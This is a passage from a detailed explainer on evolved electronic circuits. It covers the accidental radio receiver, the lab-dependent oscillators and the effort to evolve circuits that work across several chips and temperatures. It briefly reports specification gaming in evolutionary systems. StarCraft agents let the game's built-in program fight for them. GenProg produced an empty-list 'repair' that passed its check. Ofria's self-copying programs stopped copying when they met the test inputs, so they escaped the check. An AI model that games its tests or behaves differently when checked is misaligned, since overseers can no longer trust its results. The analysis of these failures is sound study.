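The main evidence for the high impedance was that, in many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close to the board. It stayed high while the hand was there, and fell if the person was earthed (electrically connected to the ground). An electrometer, an instrument for detecting electric charge, behaves the same way. A person usually carries a little static charge, which can shift the voltage of a piece of metal that is almost completely isolated electrically.

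The evidence that the signals came from the PCs is less direct. Bird and Layzell write only that it "seems" some circuits had amplified radio signals, and they don't report testing this by switching the computers off or moving the board to another room. Their explanation fits the weak and erratic output, and nobody appears to have proposed a better one.

### Later accounts

Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that a single circuit had "cheated" by becoming a radio, and quotes Layzell's reaction as "a mixture of respect and humor". Hackaday's *How To Evolve A Radio* (2018) wrongly credits the experiment to Duke University, perhaps because a Duke website hosts a copy of the paper. There was even a mistake in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, which Bird and Layzell published with two colleagues in 2003. A late change by the editors made it sound as though the researchers had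 set up the aerial and the open switch themselves, and the journal printed a correction saying that the circuits had done it.

The most recent retelling is in *AI Finds A Way* by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), a collection of 26 stories about learning systems that surprised their makers. Sixteen are new accounts by the scientists involved, but the radio story quotes only the 2002 paper and adds no first-hand detail. It also leaves out the ten runs that worked, which makes the receiver look like the outcome of the experiment rather than a by-product. Dharna and colleagues say the researchers withheld capacitors to force a non-obvious solution, whereas Bird and Layzell say they did so because capacitors are expensive to provide.

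### An oscilloscope, a soldering iron and the order of the switches

The radio was one of several evolved circuits that depended on the laboratory in unplanned ways. The earliest was a NOT gate, a circuit whose output is high when its input is low and vice versa, which Layzell evolved in his first experiments with the motherboard. The circuit could use one transistor of each of the two basic types and a power supply with a 2.8-volt line and a 0-volt line. After 2,500 generations, Layzell had an almost perfect gate that did not use the 0-volt line at all. It should not have worked, because current has to return to the supply.

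The return path ran through the oscilloscope that Layzell was using to watch the output. An oscilloscope has an input resistance of about 10 million ohms, so only a small current flowed through it, but that was enough for the gate to work. When he unplugged the oscilloscope, the gate stopped working. A simulation with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope did work, which confirms the explanation.

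When Layzell replaced the transistors in the same gate with others, the gate's score hardly changed. A circuit can therefore depend heavily on one feature of its surroundings and hardly at all on another, so we can't learn much about the effect of one by testing the other.

The true oscillators had the opposite weakness. When Layzell swapped their transistors for nominally identical ones, the output frequency changed by as much as 30 per cent. That is a shift of up to 7.5 kHz in circuits that had evolved to within 0.25 kHz of their 25 kHz target. Transistors of the same model vary widely. The BC109, one of the two types in the NOT gate, typically has a current gain of 350, but the gain can be anywhere from 200 to 800. A simple amplifier designed around one particular BC109 may fail with another. Engineers solve this with a design that needs only a minimum gain but uses about four times as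 many external components. Layzell's fitness function did not favour circuits of that kind, because every candidate used the same ten transistors.

Some of the oscillators also stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron from the mains at a nearby workbench. The laboratory had good power supplies and extensive filtering, so only a tiny disturbance can have reached the circuit. But when Layzell loaded the circuit onto the board again, it oscillated whether the iron was on or off.

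The circuit failed to oscillate when Layzell had the computer set its switches in a different order from the original, even though the finished connections were exactly the same. Bird and Layzell suggest that it relied on some initial condition, such as a charge left on part of the board, that only the original order produced. That would also explain the soldering iron's effect, since a brief disturbance could have destroyed the initial condition, and the circuit had no way to restore it while running. A diagram of the circuit would not have revealed this dependence, because it shows only the connections and not the order in which they were made.

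Bird and Layzell never found out exactly how the oscillators worked. One possibility was beating, in which two fast oscillations of nearly equal frequency combine to give a slow one. According to Layzell, beating had produced the slow pulses in Thompson's simulated network of logic gates, but measurements on a typical motherboard circuit ruled it out. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected on the board failed to oscillate. They suspected that the switches were involved. The motherboard was easier to analyse than an FPGA, but its switches sit inside sealed chips where only the input and output connections can be measured.

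Jason Lohn, who led evolvable-systems research at NASA's Ames Research Center, told Salon about a similar problem in experiments where researchers had unknowingly powered the circuits through a faulty wire. Repairing the wire often stopped many of the most promising circuits from working. He gave no figures, so this is weaker evidence than Layzell's tests.

Layzell also found a more hopeful result, similar to Thompson's when he moved a whole population to a new part of his chip. Another of Layzell's NOT gates used eight of the board's ten transistors, and removing any one of the eight broke it. But whichever transistor he removed, at least one of the 50 circuits in the final population still scored more than 75 per cent of the maximum. The same was true in almost every case when he removed two at once. Layzell suggested that evolved circuits might be portable if a manufacturer copied a whole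 population instead of only the best circuit.

### A new kind of sensor?

Bird and Layzell saw the radio as more than a failure. The experiment provided no radio sensor, and the algorithm contained no information about radio waves, yet evolution assembled a working receiver from parts intended for other purposes. They compare this to the way animals evolved new senses by reusing existing parts. In the ear, for example, a bone that was once part of the gills of fish later propped up the jaw, and later still carried vibrations to the inner ear.

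Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation cannot realistically reproduce this process. Whoever writes a simulation has to specify how each stimulus affects each sensor, and leaves out everything they consider irrelevant to keep the program fast enough. The possible connections between the device and its environment are therefore fixed before evolution begins, and the algorithm can only choose among them. A new sensor requires the device, rather than the experimenter, to determine which features of the world matter. For this to happen, they say, the device must be in the physical world, its parts must have no fixed function, and those parts must respond to many kinds of stimulus.

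One weakness of this argument is that programmers do not foresee everything their programs allow. Dharna and colleagues describe software agents meant to learn to win small battles in the computer game StarCraft II. The agents learned to leave the area where they controlled their units. The game's built-in program then took over and fought well enough to earn them a high reward. Nobody had planned this, although it happened entirely in software. The argument is stronger for physical stimuli, since a simulator that contains no radio waves cannot produce a radio. By 2003, Bird and Layzell were more cautious. They and their colleagues said it was undecided and controversial whether a purely computational process could produce basic elements that are new in this sense.

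As far as Bird and Layzell knew, only one earlier device had built its own sensor. In the 1950s the British cybernetician Gordon Pask put platinum electrodes into a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a limited current through it. Threads of iron grew between the electrodes where the most current flowed, and dissolved where it stopped. Whenever the dish's electrical output did what Pask wanted, he increased the current, which allowed more threads to grow. Vibration, temperature, magnetic fields and chemistry all influence the threads, so any of these could become an input. In about half a day, Pask trained one dish to distinguish a tone of 50 Hz from one of 100 Hz. He also grew systems that detected magnetism and acidity.

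There is little historical evidence for the ear. Bird and Di Paolo write in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* that the details of the experiments are unclear and that they know of no independent replication. Much of the story comes from Pask's collaborator Stafford Beer, who recalled decades later that he and Pask had hung a microphone out of a London window at dawn and watched the threads respond to traffic.

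If the accounts are accurate, the ear was more fully a sensor than the radio was. Pask rewarded his dish for responding differently to different sounds, so its output carried information about the sound. Layzell's fitness function rewarded a constant frequency, so a receiver scored best when the signal it picked up did not change. The radio's output depended on the computers, but selection never favoured a circuit for showing what the computers were doing. An engineer who wanted a radio detector could switch a transmitter on and off during each test and reward circuits whose output followed it.

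Bird and Layzell acknowledge that circuits with this much freedom "do not always generalise well". In the later paper, they and their colleagues say that constraints would make the circuits more robust but would remove any advantages of unconventional design, including new sensors. Layzell had raised the same worry in 1998 about Thompson's plan to test each candidate on several chips at different temperatures. He thought this was the only practical way to evolve reproducible circuits that work over a wide range of temperatures without imposing design rules. But it would also prevent evolution from using many of the physical effects he still hoped to discover, and he asked whether that was too great a limitation.

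## Why does selection under fixed conditions favour dependence on them?

Thompson's and Layzell's algorithms ranked candidate circuits by score, and every score came from one laboratory. That is enough to produce circuits that depend on the laboratory, even though nothing in either algorithm favoured fragile ones.

Let *f*(*g*, *e*) be the score that a design *g* earns under operating conditions *e*. An engineer wants a design that scores well for every *e* in the operational envelope. But if every test takes place on the same chip in the same room, under conditions *e*<sub>0</sub>, the algorithm ranks designs by *f*(*g*, *e*<sub>0</sub>) alone. Two designs with the same score under *e*<sub>0</sub> have the same expected number of offspring, even if one works throughout the envelope and the other fails when the room temperature changes.

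So selection does nothing to remove dependence, which is likely to be common for two reasons. First, designs that work throughout the envelope are a subset of those that work at *e*<sub>0</sub>, and probably a small one, so a search that doesn't select for that subset will usually end up outside it. Second, robustness tends to require a clock, extra components or a slower response. A design that relies instead on a physical property that stays the same in every test avoids these drawbacks and may score higher.

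Thompson (1995), in *Evolving Fault Tolerant Systems*, pointed out that an evolutionary algorithm has no information about what a broken component was supposed to do, so it can use a permanent fault like any other feature of the hardware. He held one memory bit of his evolved robot controller at the wrong value and let the population continue evolving. Scores dropped sharply, then recovered within ten generations, though in this experiment the controllers tolerated the faulty bit but did not use it.

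### A worked example

Suppose circuit A scores 1.00 in the laboratory and 0.20 everywhere else, while circuit B scores 0.95 everywhere. If a share *p* of the tests takes place in the laboratory, their average scores are:

A: 1.00 × *p* + 0.20 × (1 − *p*) = 0.20 + 0.80*p*

B: 0.95

A wins if its average score, 0.20 + 0.80*p*, is more than 0.95, so *p* must be above 0.9375. If an experimenter gives each candidate ten tests and runs one of those tests outside the laboratory, A's average falls to 0.92 and B wins with 0.95.

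More generally, let *d* be the specialist's lead in the laboratory (here 0.05) and *L* its deficit elsewhere (here 0.75). The generalist has the higher average score once the share of tests held elsewhere exceeds *d* / (*d* + *L*), here 6.25 per cent. A little variation is enough to eliminate a circuit that fails badly, but mild dependence is harder to eliminate. Thompson's circuit lost only about 7 per cent of its score in another region of the chip. A circuit that scores 1.00 in the laboratory and 0.93 elsewhere is only 0.02 behind B outside the laboratory, so B has the higher average only if more than 71 per cent of the tests are held there.

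This assumes that every candidate gets exactly its share of each condition. Suppose instead that each candidate has five tests, and each test has a one-in-ten chance of taking place outside the laboratory. A's expected score is still 0.92. But 59 per cent of the time (0.9<sup>5</sup>), all five tests take place in the laboratory, so A scores 1.00 and ranks above B. Thompson described the same problem with random faults, where the top scores often go to candidates that happened to avoid the faults that would have crippled them.

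Now add circuit C, which scores 0.97 in every condition that anyone tests and 0 below freezing, where nobody tests.

| Circuit | Laboratory | Other tested conditions | Below freezing (never tested) | Average, all tests in the laboratory | Average, one test in ten elsewhere | Lowest score, at least one test elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
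| C | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

C beats B whatever the mixture of tests, because no mixture includes temperatures below freezing. Two designs that perform identically in every tested condition get the same score under any rule that combines those results, however much they differ elsewhere. Varying the tests can count against C only if the weakness that makes it fail below freezing also lowers its score at some tested temperature. That is plausible if the circuit's behaviour drifts gradually as it cools, and less plausible if it fails abruptly.

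### Average or worst case?

An operational envelope is a worst-case requirement, so a device specified for 0 to 40 °C has to work at every temperature in that range. An average score lets very good performance at 20 °C make up for failure at 40 °C. Using a candidate's lowest score as its fitness prevents this. A's fitness is then 0.20 if even one test is outside the laboratory, whether that is one test in ten or one in a thousand. The circuit that scores 0.93 outside the laboratory also loses to B.

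Thompson and colleagues scored each controller for their wall-avoiding robot by its worst result in four 30-second trials, which started from different positions and headings. Three good runs could not make up for one in which the robot got stuck in a corner. They report no comparison with averaging the four results, so it is unclear how much this rule contributed to the robot's success.

Worst-case scoring has drawbacks. If every circuit in the first population scores 0 in the hardest condition, they all have a fitness of 0, and selection cannot favour the ones that do better in other conditions. Using the minimum score can also hide very small improvements, which the evolution of the tone discriminator depended on. The lowest of several noisy readings depends heavily on bad luck, and extra tests do not cancel this out as they do in an average. Finally, a circuit that scores 0.50 everywhere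 ranks above one that scores 0.49 in a single rare condition and 1.00 in all the others, though few engineers would choose it.

Finding each candidate's worst case also takes a lot of testing, because the conditions that matter depend on the design. Daniel Hillis had evolved sorting networks, which put numbers in order, alongside a population of test cases. He scored each test case by how well it exposed the networks' flaws, and this worked better than simply varying the test cases. Thompson proposed evolving a population of faults in the same way, though he warned that the two populations might cycle without making progress.

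### Three causes of failure

Accounts of evolved systems that fail outside the laboratory often merge three causes, which need different remedies.

One form of dependence is reliance on a condition that stayed constant during evolution. The device works under that condition and performs worse when it changes. A bug in a simulator can be such a condition. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes simulated swimming creatures, evolved by Karl Sims, that twitched small parts of their bodies very fast. The simulator's rounding of fast movements gave them free energy, which real water would not.

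The usual remedy is to vary whatever was held fixed, but it doesn't always work completely. Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The test inputs were always the same, and the programs evolved to stop copying when given those inputs. Ofria then drew the inputs from the same random distribution as in the main environment. Programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test by chance. He solved the problem only when he tracked copying rates in the main environment itself.

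A second cause is a fitness function that rewards the wrong behaviour. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolution. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and checked whether the numbers in each repaired version's output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. That program would pass the same check on any computer at any temperature, so varying the conditions would not help, and the researchers had to change the test instead.

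The remaining cause is the lack of a stable reference in the task. Thompson's tone discriminator, for example, had only temperature-sensitive components to keep time by. If every available reference drifts, there may be no design that works across the whole operating range, in which case no testing scheme can find one. The engineer then has to supply a clock, accept a narrower range, or hope for a design in which the drifts cancel out.

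How much drift such a circuit can tolerate depends on the task. The tone discriminator's output flickered across a band of input frequencies, and this band could rise by a factor of just over 2, or fall by a factor of about 1.5, before it reached one of the tones. The same mechanism would have tolerated far more drift if the tones had been a hundredfold apart, but it would have failed at every temperature if they had been only twofold apart, because the band spans a factor of 2.8.

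Dependence can also arise when a lenient fitness function combines with a constant feature of the setting, as happened with the evolved radio. Switching off the nearby computers during some of the tests would have lowered the receivers' scores, even without a stricter fitness function.

### Overfitting and shortcut learning

Machine learning has two similar problems. A model overfits when it learns accidental details of its training examples and so does worse on new examples from the same source. A neural network has learned a shortcut when it relies on a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, a network might recognise cows by the grass behind them.

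The tone discriminator handled new frequencies well, so it was not overfitted in the usual sense. More training examples usually reduce overfitting, but more tones at the same temperature would not have revealed the circuit's dependence on temperature. Another common remedy is a simpler model, but this circuit was already very small. Simplicity may even make such dependence worse, because making a circuit robust takes extra parts.

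Shortcut learning is a closer match, and some evolved systems clearly show it. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune in which simulated agents had to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input. The experimenters had always presented food and poison alternately, so a network could succeed by doing the opposite of whatever had last earned it a reward. The problem disappeared when they randomised the order.

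Alternation worked as a shortcut because it carried information about the right answer. The constant temperature carried none, because it was about 31 °C during both tones. The tone discriminator used temperature-dependent properties of the silicon as working parts of its mechanism, whereas the cow-recognising network uses grass as evidence. An experimenter can spot the grass in the training images and add pictures of cows on beaches. But the stray capacitance of a chip appears in no data set, and an experimenter may not know that it matters until the circuit moves to another chip.

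### Pressures towards robustness

Several features of evolution work against dependence, even when nobody varies the conditions on purpose.

A fitness landscape represents each genotype as a point and its score as the height of the ground there. Thompson and colleagues argue that noise in a device's behaviour blurs this landscape, turning jagged ground into gentler slopes that evolution can climb more easily. Small fluctuations in the conditions also penalise designs that need exact values. Suppose a circuit scores 1.00 at its ideal temperature and loses 0.02 times the square of the error in degrees. If the temperature fluctuates around that ideal with a standard deviation of 2 °C, the average loss is 0.02 × 4, or 0.08. The circuit then averages 0.92, so selection favours one that scores a steady 0.95. But evolving a circuit under fluctuations of a few degrees doesn't protect it against a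 change of 30 °C.

Unlike varying the conditions, adding random errors, or noise, to a design's score doesn't test the design in new situations. *Robustness, Evolvability and Phenotypic Complexity* (Milano, Pagliuca and Nolfi, 2017) reports experiments that added such noise while evolving simulated logic circuits. The most successful algorithm of the two standard types tested succeeded in all 30 runs without added noise at the best mutation rate, but in only one run with the most noise.

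Mutation may also favour robustness. Thompson argued that a population can never settle exactly on its best design, because mutation keeps scattering the offspring around it. A slightly lower peak with good designs all around it can therefore win against a higher, isolated one. He demonstrated this with five-bit genotypes. The string 00000 scored 10 and 11111 scored 9. Strings with four 1s scored 5, and all others scored 0. Each bit had a 20 per cent chance of flipping, so a child was an exact copy about 33 per cent of the time and had one changed bit about 41 per cent of the time. Leaving crossover aside, the expected scores of the children are roughly:

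Parent 00000: 0.33 × 10 = 3.3

Parent 11111: 0.33 × 9 + 0.41 × 5 = 5.0

Thompson started populations of 30 with every member at 00000. After 200 generations, they had nearly always moved to the neighbourhood of 11111.

This matters for hardware if a fault has the same effect as a mutation. The robot controller's genotype specified its 32 memory bits directly, so a bit stuck at the wrong value was equivalent to a mutation. Thompson imposed each of the 32 possible faults in turn and found the controller quite robust. He could not tell how much of this robustness was due to evolution, because he had no equally good controller made by other means to compare it with. He could make such a comparison on random landscapes with 20-bit genotypes, where a single mutation reduced the fitness of evolved solutions by 5 per cent less than that of equally good solutions found by exhaustive search. He called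 this difference small and did not know whether it had any practical value.

Milano and colleagues found a more serious limitation. They evolved circuits with 400 available gates to report whether the number of 1s among five bits was even. When 20 parents competed with one another and with their offspring, 95 per cent of mutations left the score unchanged. But only about a tenth of the gates contributed to the output, and only 0.52 per cent of mutations affecting those gates were harmless. The circuits withstood mutation mainly because so few of their gates contributed to the output. Thompson had suggested the same explanation for the small working core of his tone discriminator. A small core helps against a fault in one random cell, but not against a change of temperature, which affects every cell at once.

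The effect also depends on the algorithm. When all the offspring in a generation came from a single parent, mutation-tolerant families of circuits could not outcompete others, and the first perfect circuits were less robust. Some 14 per cent of their offspring did at least as well as the parent, compared with 24 per cent when parents competed. But the less robust circuits were better at improving. Every single-parent run solved the task at the best settings, compared with 57 per cent of the runs with competing parents.

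Light-seeking robots are a popular example of evolution producing a sturdier design than a human did, although the evidence is weaker than retellings suggest. In *Embodied Evolution*, Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) put eight small robots in a pen with a lamp in the middle. Each robot had two light sensors and a controller with four adjustable numbers. The robots broadcast these numbers to their neighbours by infrared, more often if they had recently reached the lamp, and less successful robots were more likely to adopt the numbers they received. A hand-designed controller steered fairly directly towards the lamp, swaying from side to side. Many of the evolved robots instead looped towards it, turning constantly in one direction and tightening or widening the curve according to the light.

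The evolved robots reached the lamp slightly more often. Watson and colleagues put the probability that they were really better at 0.935, a little short of the usual standard of evidence. They suggested several reasons why looping might work better, which they said still needed investigation. It worked at higher motor speeds, at which a swaying robot could overshoot before its sensors registered the change. It might also cope better with walls, other robots, and differences between individual machines. Or more settings of the four numbers might produce it. Lehman and colleagues, who include Watson, later stated as fact that looping was more robust to hardware differences and got stuck in corners less often, but they gave no measurements.

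The robots also worked well alone, although they had evolved in a group. But their training conditions were far from fixed. The same settings passed among eight slightly different robots, which started from random positions and kept getting in one another's way, so settings that suited only one robot would have had little chance to spread.

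## Does evolving on several chips at different temperatures produce circuits that work on all of them?

Thompson deliberately varied the conditions in which his circuits evolved, whereas the light-seeking robots met varied conditions only because eight of them shared a pen. After evolving the tone discriminator, he proposed scoring each candidate circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures. He tried smaller versions with five chips in 1998 and, together with Layzell, with four in 2000. The circuit from 2000 worked on all four chips and kept working at −50 °C. But it also had a clock signal, which the original tone discriminator lacked, so the varied conditions may not be the only reason it worked.

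### Choosing what to vary

Thompson (1998), in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*, began with the circuit he already had and drew up a list of things that changed its performance. Gordon and Bentley give seven:

- temperature
- power supply
- variations in how the chip was made
- the chip's packaging
- nearby electronics
- the load on the output, meaning whatever the output has to drive
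- the circuit's position on the chip

The limits he set on these seven defined the operational envelope. He then built the Evolvatron, an apparatus that held five FPGAs at the envelope's limits while candidate circuits ran on them.

A list like this covers the known weaknesses of one circuit, and circuits evolved from it may have others. Layzell's oscillators, for instance, depended on the order the computer set their switches in, which nobody would have thought to list beforehand.

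Testing only at the temperature extremes saves a lot of time, and there was good reason to think it would be enough for this circuit. The tone discriminator's output flickered across a band of frequencies that moved up as the chip warmed. The circuit works only if the bottom of this band is above 1 kHz and the top is below 10 kHz. If both edges rise steadily with temperature, the bottom edge is lowest on the coldest chip and the top edge is highest on the hottest, so a circuit that passes at both extremes will pass everywhere in between. But evolution could also produce a circuit that works one way when hot and another when cold, and fails at room temperature, which tests at the extremes would not detect.

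Five chips also leave most combinations untested. If each of the seven factors had only two limits, there would be 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128, combinations, and five chips could cover only five of them. Testing every pair of limits from different factors at least once would take six chips. So most of the envelope was new combinations of familiar values, and a circuit could be expected to work under them only if the factors acted more or less independently.

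### Four cases out of five

Thompson started with the final population of the original experiment, rather than random circuits, and continued evolving it on the five chips. Gordon and Bentley report that a level of robustness evolved "in four out of five cases".

Gordon and Bentley don't say what the cases were. Since they describe one population and five chips, they probably mean that the circuits came to work on four of the chips and not on the fifth, but they could also mean five separate runs. Either way, the figure describes how well circuits did under the conditions that selected them, not their success rate on new chips. Gordon and Bentley also point out that nothing guaranteed robustness throughout the envelope.

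It was still an advance on a circuit that made errors when someone opened the windows. Gordon and Bentley note that varying the operating conditions helped, whereas varying the inputs in Miller and Thomson's multiplier experiments had not. They suggest that the evolutionary algorithm and the design of the chip both favoured robust circuits. The chip's role is plausible, because Xilinx designed the XC6216 for digital circuits that work at any ordinary temperature. Many of its possible configurations must therefore be robust already, so there are plenty for a search that rewards robustness to find.

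The following year, *Explorations in Design Space* (Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum, 1999) presented the approach as a way to evolve robustness tailored to the task, the circuit and the medium. Thompson's scheme would give each circuit only the protection its specification requires, whereas conventional design rules give every circuit the same broad protection whether it needs it or not. The three researchers claimed only that radically unconventional circuits of practical use were "in sight".

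### The second experiment

*Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (Thompson and Layzell, 2000) reports an experiment that kept the earlier task but changed nearly everything else. The most detailed account outside that paper is *Aplicação de algoritmos evolutivos em circuitos eletrônicos* by Silva and Floriano (2009), two students at the University of São Paulo.

Thompson and Layzell tested every candidate on four XC6216 chips, which differed in manufacturer, temperature, power supply and interface to the computer. Each candidate occupied a different 10 by 10 region on each chip. The four chips ran simultaneously, according to slides from a talk by Silva and Floriano (2009), *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*.

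They also supplied all four chips with a clock, a steady signal of nominally 6 MHz from a single external crystal. Each cell of the XC6216 contains a flip-flop, a one-bit memory that takes in a new value only when the clock ticks, and one of the cell's settings determines whether its output passes through the flip-flop. Evolution could therefore make any cell's output change only on clock ticks or at any time. The circuits did not have to be synchronous, with every part timed by the clock.

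The clock makes the task much easier. The high half of a 1 kHz cycle lasts 3,000 ticks of a 6 MHz clock, and that of a 10 kHz cycle lasts 300. A circuit that can tell those two numbers apart doesn't need a slowly leaking charge.

### Scoring by the worst chip

Each test consisted of tones lasting a tenth of a second, against half a second in 1996, with equal numbers of both frequencies in random order. An analogue integrator on each chip measured the average output voltage during each tone. For chip *c*, the score was:

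*E*<sub>c</sub> = 1/(2*T*) × | (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − (sum of the 10 kHz readings) | − *P*<sub>c</sub>

where *T* is the number of tones. The first part is essentially the old fitness function. The second, *P*<sub>c</sub>, is a penalty for flickering:

*P*<sub>c</sub> = *w* × 1/(2*T*) × sum over all tones of max(*R* − 1, 0)

Here *R* is the number of times the output dropped from high to low during a tone, up to 255. One drop per tone carries no penalty, presumably because the output sometimes has to change when the tone does. The weight *w* began at zero, so flickering was not penalized at first.

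The old function could hardly detect brief spikes, because a one-microsecond spike in a tenth-of-a-second tone changes the average voltage by one part in 100,000, well within the noise. A counter counts that spike as one. Starting *w* at zero and raising it later let evolution get the averages roughly right before it had to clean up the waveform.

A candidate's fitness was the lowest of its scores on the four chips, so good results on three could not make up for a failure on the fourth.

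Thompson and Layzell searched at random until they found a circuit that did better than a trivial one. They started evolution from that circuit so that selection would have something to act on.

### One parent at a time

The evolutionary algorithm was simple. It kept one current circuit, without a population or crossover. To make a variant, it picked one of the 100 cells at random, picked one of that cell's ten multiplexers (switches that pass on one of several signals), and set it to select a different input. It did this three times, so each variant differed from its parent in at most three of 1,000 settings. If the variant scored worse, the algorithm undid the changes. Someone watching the run decided when to stop.

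Much of the search depended on neutral mutations, which make no immediate difference to fitness. Gordon and Bentley describe networks of genotypes with the same fitness, along which a population can drift until it reaches one that further mutations can improve. They cite work by Vassilev and Miller on simulated multipliers, which were harder to evolve when neutral mutations were forbidden.

Scoring each circuit by its worst result across the four chips probably made more mutations neutral. As long as the same chip stays the worst and its score doesn't change, a mutation can change the other three scores without affecting fitness. This gives the search more freedom, but it also lets performance on the better chips decline towards that of the worst.

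### A circuit that works in the simulator

The finished circuit worked well on all four chips. Silva and Floriano mention one shortcoming: it took a few input cycles to respond to a change of tone, rather than the ideal half cycle. The circuit ran for 24 hours without an unwanted change of output. Cooling it to −50 °C had no effect, whereas the 1996 circuit had begun to make errors at 23.5 °C.

Thompson and Layzell then tried the circuit in PSpice, a standard simulator, with signals that were always either 0 or 1 and a delay for each component. It worked without any fine adjustment of the simulator's settings, and Gordon and Bentley say that it behaved exactly as the real circuit did. The original tone discriminator had never worked in simulation.

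The circuit's core is an oscillator made of three cells, and how it flips depends on the input frequency. For one tone it flips an odd number of times and ends in the opposite state, while for the other it ends in the state it started in. On its own, this core would hold the output steady for one tone and reverse it on every cycle for the other. The remaining cells correct this by delaying the signal that the core feeds back to itself. But Silva and Floriano say in their talk that nobody can explain exactly why the circuit works.

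A mechanism that depends on whether a count is odd or even fails if the count is off by one. Counting that accurately would be very hard with gates whose speed changes with temperature, and much easier with a crystal oscillator to synchronize them.

### Would it work on a fifth chip?

Neither Gordon and Bentley nor Silva and Floriano describe a test on a chip that had not been used during evolution. Success on the four training chips is only limited evidence that the circuit would work on others. If one chip in ten would make the finished circuit fail, it would still have about a 66 per cent chance of working on four randomly chosen chips (0.9<sup>4</sup>), and it would take 29 chips to bring that chance below 5 per cent. The actual evidence is weaker than this calculation implies, because evolution continued until the circuit worked on those four chips in particular. However, Thompson and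 Layzell chose the chips to be as different as possible, which makes them a more informative test than four ordinary chips.

The result at −50 °C counts as extrapolation only if no chip was that cold during evolution.

The simulation is better evidence than either. PSpice played no part in selecting the circuit, and the simulated version had no stray coupling between neighbouring cells, no leaking charge and no local irregularities in the silicon. A circuit that works there can't need any of these, so it must rely only on logic, delays and a clock, which manufacturers undertake to provide on every chip. This is why engineers can trust a conventional design on chips they have never tested, and the same reasoning applies, at least in part, to this circuit.

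The manufacturer's guarantee applies only in part because the circuit breaks some of the usual design rules. Gordon and Bentley report that the simulated waveforms were full of transient signals, which a conventional designer would have allowed to settle before they mattered. The simulator also flagged an error in one cell, where the flip-flop's input sometimes changes at the wrong moment relative to the clock. The flip-flop may then store either a 0 or a 1, and the guarantee doesn't cover that case. Engineers have the same problem with any outside signal that is out of step with the clock, and they usually pass it through an extra flip-flop to make errors very unlikely. The evolved circuit ran for a day without a visible error, so the fault may be harmless.

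Thompson concluded that evolution can find circuits that are digital, and so robust, but that human digital designers would not produce. It had done so without being required to. The rules did not forbid using stray capacitance, but the four different chips had little of it in common.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to the chips and how much to the clock. The 1998 circuits came from a clockless ancestor and apparently failed in one case out of five, while the 2000 circuit had a clock and worked everywhere it was tested. But the two experiments also differed in starting point, algorithm and number of chips, and neither account mentions the obvious control of evolving a circuit with the clock on a single chip and then testing it on the others. If that circuit worked on them too, the clock would be the main reason for the 2000 result.

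The clock was also the one thing that never varied. All four chips received the same signal from the same crystal, so the circuit may well depend on a frequency close to 6 MHz. Engineers would find that dependence easy to accept, because cheap crystals keep their frequency to within about 0.01% and are far easier to supply with every device than a particular piece of silicon.

### Mixing hardware and simulation

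A simulator can also serve as one of the training conditions, which is useful because a circuit that no simulator can reproduce is very hard to analyse or to build in another form. Adrian Stoica and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory evolved networks of transistors on real hardware and found that some of them did not work in simulation. Martin Trefzer later evolved basic logic gates on a reconfigurable array of transistors, and about half of his successful circuits failed when simulated.

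In 2000, Stoica's group proposed a remedy they called mixtrinsic evolution. As Gordon and Bentley describe it, the algorithm tests some candidates in each generation on the hardware and the rest in the simulator. No candidate needs to be tested both ways, so the number of tests stays the same.

Testing each candidate in only one randomly chosen setting can still favor circuits that work in both, because a line of descent has to survive many rounds of testing. Suppose a circuit scores 1.00 on the hardware and 0.20 in simulation, and each candidate has an even chance of either test. Half the time this circuit beats a generalist that scores 0.95 in both, but the test is chosen at random again for each of its offspring. The chance that a single line of descent is tested only on the hardware for ten generations running is 1 in 1,024, and it is likely to lose whenever it is tested in simulation.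 The generalist's line scores well on either test. Selection is noisier than it would be if every candidate took both tests and kept the lower score, and a good specialist can hold the lead for a while, but each generation needs half as many tests.

Evolving a circuit to work both in a simulator fixed at 27 °C and on one chip in a laboratory at about the same temperature does not select for heat tolerance. It only prevents the circuit from relying on quirks of the chip that the simulator omits, or on very large currents that the simulator allows and the chip does not.

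Stoica and colleagues also suggested reversing the method by rewarding circuits that behave differently in hardware and in simulation. Such a search would look for physical effects that the simulator leaves out, the kind that Layzell feared evolution would not discover if circuits were tested on several chips. Any circuit it found would presumably be difficult to move to another chip.

### From simulation to silicon

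If a circuit on a reconfigurable chip performs poorly, evolution can always resume. A circuit whose transistors and wiring are fixed at the factory can't be evolved further, and the physical device wasn't used during its evolution.

Stoica's group evolved a small logic gate that can work as either a NAND gate or a NOR gate. Its layout was more compact than the conventional solution, which is to build one of each and select between them. The group had the gate made in a 0.5-micrometre process, and it behaved much as it had in simulation. Koza's analogue circuits had not made this transition from simulation to hardware. However, the result covers only one small gate, which is an easier case than a circuit that has to keep time.

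### Parts that fail

Component failure is another condition that experimenters can vary. Thompson argued in 1995 that fault tolerance could be part of the task that evolution solves, instead of being achieved through redundancy, the usual method.

Redundancy helps less when the circuit that combines the copies can also fail. If every gate has a 1 per cent chance of failing, a circuit that needs all ten of its gates works 90.4 per cent of the time. Three copies could be connected to a voter, a four-gate circuit that outputs the majority result. With a perfect voter, the whole system would work 97.4 per cent of the time, but because the voter's gates can also fail, the figure is 93.6 per cent, using 34 gates instead of ten. For a circuit of only two gates, adding copies and a voter reduces reliability, because the voter is more likely to fail than the original circuit.

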